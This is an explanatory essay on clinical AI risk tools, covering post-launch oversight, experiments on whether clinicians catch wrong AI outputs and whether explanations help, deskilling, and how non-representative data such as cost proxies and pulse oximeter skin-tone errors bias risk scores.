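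In the newsletter article *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. This does not establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight ends once the software goes live. Researchers often write up a tool soon after launch and leave out routine committee work, so a hospital may have oversight that its study does not report. Yesil does not name the review, so it is hard to check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as formal. Duke's committee, which included doctors and nurses, is at least one exception to Yesil's conclusion.

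Published guidance may be part of the reason. *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (Evans, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing or evaluating these tools. None suggested involving practitioners in monitoring after launch, and nine made no recommendations about practitioners. A hospital could follow this guidance and still leave monitoring to data staff, who may not know that a ward has changed how it uses a test.

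### Small hospitals, vendors and pressure from above

An academic centre can spare data scientists, but many small hospitals have none. Sendak and colleagues concede that institutions without this expertise may face extra costs. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) says that smaller organisations may need to set up their own governance. This is reasonable advice, but they would still need staff to carry it out. Small hospitals also take longer to detect a fault. At a hospital a tenth of Northfield's size, a fall from 12 correct alerts to seven in three months could easily be chance. Small hospitals could pool their results or pay a larger hospital to monitor the tool for them, but each would still need somebody on site who can switch it off.

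Vendors may also hinder oversight by keeping a model secret or changing it without explaining how. Outsiders can still measure a secret model's performance, as researchers at Michigan did with the first Epic model, but they cannot easily find the cause of a fault or repair it. Before signing a contract, a hospital can insist on the right to export every score, publish its test results and receive notice of updates. A large health system has more power to demand these terms than a rural hospital.

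The most troubling objection is that an organisation can use its authority to override clinical judgement instead of supporting it. In 2023, families of patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used the tool to stop paying for nursing care that doctors considered necessary, and disciplined employees who departed from its predictions. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

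The plaintiffs also say that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Even if that is correct, it is not the tool's error rate, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Someone would have to review a random sample of all the denials to find out how many were wrong.

Hospitals can exert similar pressure unintentionally. If managers judge doctors by how many alerts lead to antibiotics, a doctor who correctly decides that a patient does not have sepsis will look careless. Duke's weekly reports partly avoided this by counting treatment only for patients whom a doctor had agreed to treat. PS News (2023) describes a two-year study by Elish and Watkins, who found that Sepsis Watch upset the usual hierarchy by having nurses alert doctors to patients whom the doctors would normally have assessed first. This may be good for patients when the nurse is right, but when the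 tool is wrong, the doctor must be free to disagree with both the nurse and the software, and the hospital must record the doctor's reasons without treating the disagreement as noncompliance.

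## Whether clinicians catch wrong outputs, and whether explanations help

Letting clinicians overrule a risk tool protects patients only if the clinicians can tell when the tool is wrong. Researchers have mostly tested whether they can by giving them written cases, called vignettes, with computer advice that is sometimes wrong.

### What an experiment has to measure

Such an experiment needs to measure separately how often clinicians accept the tool's output when it is right and how often they reject it when it is wrong. A clinician who accepts every output scores 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. Appropriate reliance means doing well on both. Ignoring good advice lowers the first score, and automation bias lowers the second.

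Two doctors can have the same overall accuracy even if only one of them catches the tool's errors. Suppose a tool is right for 88 of 100 patients. A doctor who copies every answer gets 88 right. Her colleague accepts 80 of the 88 right answers and corrects 8 of the 12 wrong ones, so he also gets 88 right. If a software fault later made the tool wrong for 40 of every 100 patients, the first doctor would get 60 right. The second would get about 81 right if he accepted and corrected answers at the same rates as before.

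Researchers also need to know what clinicians would have answered without the tool, because a doctor who agrees with a wrong output might have made the same mistake on her own.

### A biased model and its heatmaps

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part in an online survey. Each saw up to nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

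Clinicians assessed the first two vignettes without AI, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0%. In the next six, they also saw a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a saliency map with each prediction and 231 to see the prediction alone.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
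|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps explaining its output highlighted signs of age such as bone density, well outside the lungs. Clinicians' accuracy fell almost as much with the maps as without them. Without the maps, most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed diseases patients did not have. Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the model's faults to be obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on it.

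The explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss (interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have done nothing or helped somewhat. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done about four points worse than with no AI.

Whether a hospital would gain from such a tool depends on how often it is biased. If we take the results with explanations at face value, the gain of 4.4 points and the loss of 9.1 points cancel out when about a third of patients get biased predictions. Without explanations, the break-even point is about a fifth. These figures are rough because the underlying estimates are uncertain, but they show that a tool can help on average while seriously harming one group, such as patients over 80.

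### Neurosurgeons reading brain scans

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons and trainees in Canada to judge from MRI scans whether brain tumours were glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower grade. For each of 25 scans, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's prediction and answered again, then saw a saliency map and answered a third time. The AI was right on 88% of the scans, and participants knew how well it had performed in testing.

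Average accuracy rose from 82.5% unaided to 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map, though the second increase could be due to chance. Readers can use the published counts of individual decisions to separate the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones.

| | Before seeing the AI | With prediction | With prediction and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's answer when it was right | 576 of 670 (86%) | 612 of 670 (91%) | 616 of 670 (92%) |
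| Gave a different answer when it was wrong | 50 of 89 (56%) | 42 of 89 (47%) | 43 of 89 (48%) |

Seeing the prediction made participants more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy improved because the AI was right far more often. In the 50 decisions where they had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they switched to the AI's answer in only eight. Most of the errors they shared with the AI were ones they had already made before seeing its prediction.

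The maps changed 13 answers, nine of them for the better. Jin and colleagues had compared 16 explanation methods and picked the one that most faithfully reflected the model's calculation, so the small effect is probably not due to an unfaithful explanation. The researchers think the maps failed because they marked a region without describing the clinical features there, which left doctors with nothing to check. The fixed order may also have mattered, since participants had already committed to an answer twice before they saw the map.

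Participants did no better than the AI alone, whether or not they had the maps. A hospital that keeps a doctor in charge to correct the software would want the two together to do better than either alone.

### What the 2026 review found

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI models for medical images. Most were small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% at high risk of bias.

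Among the studies that measured each effect directly, 25 of 33 found that clinicians could understand the explanations, 24 of 33 found more trust, and 23 of 34 found better decisions. The last count does not isolate the effect of explanations, because a study could qualify if clinicians with AI and explanations made better decisions than clinicians with no AI. The reviewers list the neurosurgeon study as positive for that reason, although nearly all of its gain came from the AI's prediction.

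Only six studies directly tested whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. One of the two that found harm was the COVID-19 study described earlier, in which clinicians accepted most of the wrong predictions. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer, and more detailed explanations made their diagnoses less accurate but had no effect on trust.

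Another study in the review tested ophthalmologists on what six kinds of AI output meant and found that they often misjudged how well they understood them. Many other studies only asked clinicians whether an explanation was clear, so their results may not show whether clinicians understood it. More understanding and trust are good for patients only when the output deserves that trust, and very few studies checked whether it did.

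### Where explanations did help

The two studies in the review that found a safety benefit both used explanations designed to make clinicians think again. One used "frictional" AI, which deliberately slowed the reader down. The other used "judicial" explanations, which set out contrasting arguments as opposing sides do in court. Ordinary saliency maps, by contrast, show only what supports the model's answer.

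Explanations in words have also done better than coloured maps. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a scan and a short history. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in.

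| Form of advice | Change in accuracy compared with no AI, in points (95% CI) | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

The results are ranges because Spitzer and colleagues counted cases with correct explanations separately from cases with incorrect ones. For the list, they counted radiologists as following the advice if their diagnosis was the first one listed.

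Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors. Their figures support this only when reasoning is compared with a list of possible diagnoses. Radiologists who saw reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw a bare diagnosis, but they were clearly more willing to accept right advice. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, in 80% of cases compared with 75%. The advantage of reasoning remained after the researchers statistically adjusted for this difference, but not when they looked only at cases where all three forms of output were equally right or wrong.

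Even so, written reasoning can include claims that a radiologist can check, unlike a coloured patch over part of a lung on an X-ray map. In one case, the reasoning listed masses in the liver and damage to the vertebrae as evidence that a tumour in the eye had spread. A radiologist can look for both on the scans, even if the text misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

### Training and experience

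Teaching doctors about AI might help them catch its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint from a team led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at Lahore University of Management Sciences, reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to judge their output critically.

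The physicians had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them got the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to the advice for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants chose to look at the advice. Reviewers who did not know which group each physician was in then scored the physician's list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

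Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). The group with partly wrong advice also named the right diagnosis as their first choice less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. If the whole 14-point difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases would be about 28 points lower on average.

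So 20 hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from wrong advice. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every physician had taken it. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so physicians given partly wrong advice may still have done as well as they would have alone.

Long experience offers some protection against wrong outputs. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

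| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the tool's suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. When the suggestions were wrong, even the most experienced readers got more than half of the mammograms wrong. A department that tested a new tool only on cases the tool got right would see no reason to worry about leaving a junior doctor alone with it.

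### When doctors leave good advice unused

Doctors can also rely on a tool too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose vignettes using their usual reference sources, either with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the same cases, the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

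The physicians with access may not have asked the model the right questions, or may have trusted their own first idea over its answer. Either way, they missed most of the possible benefit. If a hospital responded to the Lahore trial only by warning its doctors against AI, it could make this problem worse. The doctors might reject more of the wrong outputs, but they would probably reject more of the right ones too.

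### Why wrong outputs get through

One cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" before looking at the X-ray is likely to search for signs of it and may stop when she finds one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list of five diagnoses had a similar effect. The list looks complete, so a radiologist may pick the best of the five even when none fits.

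Checking also takes time and rarely finds an error. If a tool is right 95% of the time and checking one output takes three minutes, a doctor spends an average of one hour checking for every wrong output she meets, and she may not recognise it. On most days, skipping the check will seem sensible. The registration of the first Lahore trial, reproduced by MedPath, lists time pressure, tiredness at the end of long shifts and a sense of shared responsibility as things that worsen automation bias. This is plausible, but the trial did not test it because everyone had the same time limit.

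By contrast, when most sepsis alerts are false, nurses may start to dismiss true ones. So the same nurse can trust one tool too much and another too little, depending on how often each has been right. General advice to be more sceptical, or more open-minded, would suit only one of these tools.

### Loss of skill

A clinician has to be able to do a task herself to reject a wrong output, and she may lose that ability if the software usually does the task for her. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths. They looked only at procedures done without the AI, 795 in the three months before its introduction and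 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The doctors were experienced, which makes the result more worrying. But the study did not randomly assign patients to either period, or to a procedure with or without AI in the second. Patients examined without AI after the change may have differed from those examined before it, and the centres were also busier after the change. Three months is a short time for a skill to fade, so the doctors may instead have been paying less attention because they were used to the software pointing things out. In that case a reminder might restore their performance, whereas a lost skill would need practice.

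Later work extends the concern to trainees, who might never acquire the skill. The review *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that students who rely on language models for answers may not learn to build their own list of possible diagnoses. Much of the support for this comes from opinion pieces and surveys. It is also unclear how far the colonoscopy result applies to risk tools, because spotting a growth on a moving image is a visual skill, and the ability to judge which of 20 ward patients is getting worse may fade at a different rate.

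### Judging before seeing the output

If anchoring is the problem, clinicians could record their own judgement before seeing the tool's prediction. This keeps an independent opinion on file and makes any change of mind visible. Recording a judgement first may partly explain why the neurosurgeons resisted wrong predictions better than the mammogram readers did, although the two studies differed in many other ways.

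Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice seems to protect people from bad advice partly by making them slower to take any advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on older diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis but helped little afterwards. In the neurosurgeon study, participants who had started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one in only 36 of 94 decisions. Judging first therefore suits a tool that is often wrong, but not one that is more accurate than its users.

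Recording a nurse's own judgment first is also hard with alerts, because a sepsis alert appears before anyone has asked for the nurse's assessment. A hospital could have nurses rate their concern about each patient at the start of a shift, before they see any scores. Doing this for a random sample of patients would add little work and would show how often the tool changes nurses' minds.

### Showing when an output is doubtful

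Warnings on doubtful cases might help clinicians focus their checks there. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a second randomised trial, reported in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The trial gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with deliberate errors in the advice for three vignettes. Half of the physicians saw only the advice. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a traffic-light rating of each answer.

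The rating was the average of scores from three language models from different families. According to the trial's registry record, as reproduced by Syfrah (2026), the light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, scores of 95%, 80% and 65% would average 80%, and the light would be red.

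Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence so far that a change to the screen can reduce the harm from wrong advice, but the true effect could be trivial or large. The physicians saw both cues together, so their effects can't be separated. The published summary gives only one overall score, so it doesn't show whether physicians rejected more of the wrong advice, made better use of the right advice, or both.

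The warning may work less well on a ward than it did in the study, because the study's errors were inserted deliberately. If a researcher puts a mistake into an answer, three other models have a good chance of giving a different answer. But if a language model makes the mistake itself, perhaps because the textbooks are out of date, models trained on much the same text may make the same one. The light would then be green for a wrong answer, and a doctor who had learned to trust the light would be less likely to check the answer than if there were no light.

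It is also hard to show clinicians how uncertain a tool is. *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* showed surgeons several displays for a tool that outlines structures during pituitary surgery. One display gave a certainty score averaged over each outlined structure. This score could be high even if the tool was unsure about the edge next to an artery. A map of certainty would show the uncertain edge, but a surgeon would have to find time to read it.

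### Tools that decline to answer

Some tools could give no output when their confidence is low. Suppose a tool would be wrong for 100 of 1,000 patients, and 60 of those errors are among its 200 lowest-confidence outputs. If it withholds those 200, the remaining 800 contain 40 errors, so the error rate falls from 10% to 5%.

Patients benefit only if clinicians do better than the tool on the 200 cases it has passed back, which are likely to be hard. If clinicians get 70 of them wrong and the tool would have got 60 wrong, abstention has done harm. Clinicians would also need to keep in practice, since the tool would be sending them only the difficult cases. Abstention also doesn't prevent confident errors. A model that has learned to treat old age as a sign of pneumonia may wrongly diagnose it from an 85-year-old's X-ray with high confidence.

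### Second readers

A second person can catch errors the first one missed, provided the two work independently. If each misses 20% of errors for unrelated reasons, together they will miss only 4%. But if both look at the same AI prediction first, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and together they could miss close to 20%.

Hospitals cannot afford a second reader for every output, so they might ask for one only when the doctor and the AI disagree. Under this rule, a colleague would have reviewed 144 of the 759 initial decisions in the neurosurgeon study, but not the 39 in which the surgeon and the AI had made the same mistake. A hospital that uses this rule also needs to check a random sample of the cases where the doctor and the AI agree.

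The AI can be the second reader instead. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, doctors checked each of 20 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung before seeing the AI's marking of it. The AI ended up "redirecting rather than reducing" the use of CT scans, in the words of the study's subtitle. An AI that reads second can find what a doctor overlooked without influencing her first look, but she may look less carefully if she knows that it will read after her.

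### What vignettes cannot show

Almost all of this evidence comes from people reading cases at a computer. They cannot examine the patient, repeat a blood test or ask a nurse what happened overnight, so they may catch fewer errors than they would at the bedside. But they also know they are being tested, work without interruption and, in some studies, have ten minutes or more per case, so they might catch more errors than they would on a busy ward.

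Errors were also unusually frequent in both Lahore trials, where the advice was wrong in half of the cases for some or all participants. A physician who spots one error may become suspicious of the rest of the advice, but a doctor using a tool that is wrong one time in 50 has no such prompt. No vignette study lasts long enough to show what happens after a year of use.

The few results from practice differ. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated readings of heart tracings in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. Ud Din and colleagues describe an emergency department where 45 physicians saw an AI's predictions with saliency maps while treating patients and changed none of their diagnoses.

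*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. The researchers checked whether doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments by testing whether a computer program could distinguish the notes of doctors who had used it from those of doctors who had not. The program did little better than guessing, which the researchers take as strong evidence that doctors did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. This does not show that doctors would have caught the chatbot's errors, because the result could have been the same if they had ignored it completely.

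Simulations can close part of the gap. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians talked to a simulated patient and had to ask for each piece of information themselves. The researchers compared how often physicians submitted a diagnosis that matched a wrong AI suggestion when they could see the suggestion and when they could not. This distinguishes physicians who were misled by the AI from those who would have made the same mistake without it.

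Wrong risk estimates are also harder to identify than wrong diagnoses, a difficulty that most of these experiments avoid. A predicted risk of 20% is not wrong just because the patient deteriorates. Researchers can study wrong estimates only when they know what the estimate should have been, for example because somebody entered a weight of 7 kg instead of 70 kg, or because the tool is known to underestimate risk in patients who take steroids.

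### What a decisive trial would look like

Jin and colleagues divide the testing of clinical AI into four phases, like those of drug trials. In the first, researchers test the model alone, and in the second, they test clinicians using it on simulated tasks. The third is a randomised trial in real care, and the fourth is monitoring after release. Most experiments on whether clinicians catch errors belong to the second phase.

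A trial could settle whether clinicians catch wrong outputs, and whether explanations help, by randomly assigning wards to usual care, the tool's output alone, or the output with explanations and warnings on doubtful cases. Comparing the last two groups would show what the explanations and warnings add, which a comparison with usual care cannot do. For a random sample of patients, clinicians would record their own estimate before seeing the tool's. Planting errors in real patients' care would be unethical, so reviewers who did not know each patient's group would have to identify the tool's natural errors afterwards. The trial would report how often clinicians accepted right outputs and rejected wrong ones, and what happened to the patients.

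A study of whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong outputs would have to be large, because good tools make few errors. Suppose clinicians reject half of the wrong outputs without explanations and 65% with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, researchers would need about 170 wrong outputs in each group. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, that means roughly 3,400 outputs per group, and more because clinicians on the same ward tend to behave alike. A single large hospital could collect that many within a year. It could then switch the tool off for some shifts and measure whether its staff still recognise deteriorating patients as well as they did before they had the tool.

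## What non-representative data does to a risk tool

The experiments in the last section mostly tested whether clinicians could catch individual wrong outputs. A tool's risk estimates can also be off by several percentage points for a whole group of patients, such as people over 80 or people with dark skin. No single output looks wrong, so a careful clinician could use the tool for years without noticing. A common cause is non-representative data, meaning training or test data that don't match the patients the tool is used on. The data can differ in which patients they include, what staff measured, or how outcomes were recorded.

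### Right overall and wrong for one group

Suppose a tool gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% risk of deterioration.

| | Patients | Predicted to deteriorate | Deteriorated | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 90 | 81 | 9% |
| Group B | 100 | 10 | 19 | 19% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10% |

The tool is perfectly calibrated across the hospital as a whole, but it understates the risk in group B by almost half. It overstates the risk in group A by only one percentage point, but group A is nine times as large, so the two errors cancel out. If the hospital calls a senior doctor at a predicted risk of 15%, it won't call one for anyone in group B, although the group's average risk is above 15%.

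A hospital can check the tool in each group separately, but the estimates for small groups are uncertain. If ten patients in a group deteriorated and the tool flagged eight of them, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 97%, so the tool might be missing more than half of such patients or almost none. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side would take about 250 patients who deteriorated. At group B's rate of deterioration, that means about 1,300 patients from group B, and 13,000 patients in all if group B makes up a tenth of them.

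The same problem affects calibration. If a small hospital had only 30 patients from group B and six deteriorated, the interval for their risk would run from about 8% to 39%. This includes the predicted 10%, so the hospital could truthfully report "no significant difference" even if the tool was understating their risk by half.

### How data produce such errors

A risk tool can be less accurate for a group because too few of its patients were in the training data. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimise total error, and the largest group contributes most of that total. Suppose each extra unit of a blood marker should add one point to a score in group A and three points in group B. If nine-tenths of the training patients belong to group A, and the marker varies about as much in both groups, a model that minimises squared error with one shared weight will give the marker a weight of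 about 1.2 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3). That is close to the correct weight for group A but less than half the correct weight for group B.

Adding more patients to the training data would not help if a measurement works less well in one group. If a device reads too high in some patients, that error enters the training records and, later, the live score. More patients also would not help if developers trained the model on a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters.

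Records also show outcomes only for people who received care. Two groups of 1,000 people might each have 100 cases of a disease. If doctors test 90% of the people in one group but only 50% in the other, the records will show 90 cases in the first group and 50 in the second. A model trained on these records will predict risks of 9% and 5%, although the true risk is 10% in both groups. Both predictions will look correct in an audit that uses the same records. To find the missing cases, somebody has to test a random sample of the people whom doctors would not normally have tested.

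Finally, patients, equipment and habits change between places and over time. The first Epic Sepsis Model, for example, ranked patients less accurately in an outside test than its maker had reported. A hospital can have several of these problems at once, and each needs a different fix.

### A tool that predicted cost instead of illness

The best-known case involves software that American health systems use to choose patients for care management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used tool at a large academic hospital, comparing the scores and later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling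 anyone above the 55th percentile.

At the same score, Black patients were sicker than White patients. At the cut-off for the top 3%, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Counts of diagnoses depend on who gets diagnosed, so the researchers also compared test results. At the same score, Black patients had worse results for blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. The researchers then simulated a fair list by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

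The tool did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict next year's medical costs, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of spending understated how ill Black patients were. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance does not explain the gap in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, including access to transport, the demands of work and childcare, doctors' attitudes, and Black patients' lower trust in the health system.

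To test this explanation, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, each on a different label and again without race as an input. The table shows what share of all costs and of all active chronic conditions each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

| What the model predicts | Share of costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
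| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models look reasonable on the usual measures of accuracy, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last. A developer choosing among them on accuracy alone would have had little reason to think about race.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then changed the label to an index that combined health and cost, without changing the inputs or the training method. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The repair assumes that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme, which the study did not test.

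### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

The error can also begin in a device. A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. Many deterioration tools use this estimate. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* showed in experiments on pigs that pigment makes the absorption of red light less sensitive to changes in oxygen, which distorts the estimate.

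In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared pulse oximeter readings with oxygen measured directly in arterial blood. They used 10,789 pairs of measurements from 1,333 White and 276 Black inpatients at the University of Michigan, according to HealthDay's *Pulse Oximeter Readings May Be Inaccurate in Black Patients* (2021). When the oximeter showed a fairly reassuring 92% to 96%, the true saturation was below 88% in 12% of measurements from Black patients and 4% from White patients. The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020) reports that the figures were 17% and 6% in a second group of patients from several hospitals.

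In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin colour with an instrument, because race is only a rough guide to skin tone. They tested five fingertip devices that the National Health Service in England had given patients to use at home during the pandemic. The study covered 11,018 pairs of readings from 903 patients in 24 intensive care units. On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with darker skin. Even a small error matters near a threshold, and the health service had told people to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or less. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the devices still showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements from patients with darker skin, depending on the model, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% for lighter skin. False alarms were less common with darker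 skin. These patients were critically ill and on ventilators, so the rates may differ for people at home.

The error can pass straight into a risk score. The National Early Warning Score, which British hospitals use to spot deterioration, gives 3 points for a saturation of 91% or less and 1 point for 94% or 95%. If a patient's true saturation is 91% but his oximeter shows 94%, and his other signs add 3 points, his score is 4 when it should be 6. Hospitals normally call for an urgent review at 5, so he doesn't get one, even though the formula is short, public and correctly applied.

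It is less clear how much harm follows. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a meta-analysis, found that undetected low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients, but found insufficient evidence on unequal clinical harm. It did find fairly consistent evidence that patients with undetected low oxygen do worse than others.

Checking the oximeter once against a blood sample only partly solves the problem. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found that, in American veterans' hospitals, a recent match between the two gave some assurance that a later normal oximeter reading was safe for White patients, but less assurance for Black patients. The error is larger on average for Black patients and also varies, so staff cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

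How many devices pass depends on the test. In *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment*, 28 of the 34 oximeters tested on healthy adults met a 2017 international standard, but only 22 met the tighter limit that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended in 2013. The FDA's draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), proposes stronger tests, in which manufacturers would study more people and assess their skin tone with both a colour scale and an instrument, according to the agency's announcement. Voluntary advice has had limited effect so far. In a study described by Sleep Review, only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 mentioned race, ethnicity or skin colour.

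### An X-ray model and the hospital behind the image

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed how differences between hospitals can make a model look better than it is. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland and a network in Indiana. According to the reports, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's.

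A neural network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Even the 0.931 was misleading, because most of the apparent accuracy came from ranking Mount Sinai's patients above the NIH's. Within Mount Sinai alone the AUROC was 0.805, and within the NIH it was 0.733. Giving every Mount Sinai patient a higher risk than every NIH patient, without using the images, produced an AUROC of 0.861.

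The researchers trained another network to identify which hospital each image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from both hospitals. They then built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUROC at the same hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
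| 9% and 1% | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.64 |

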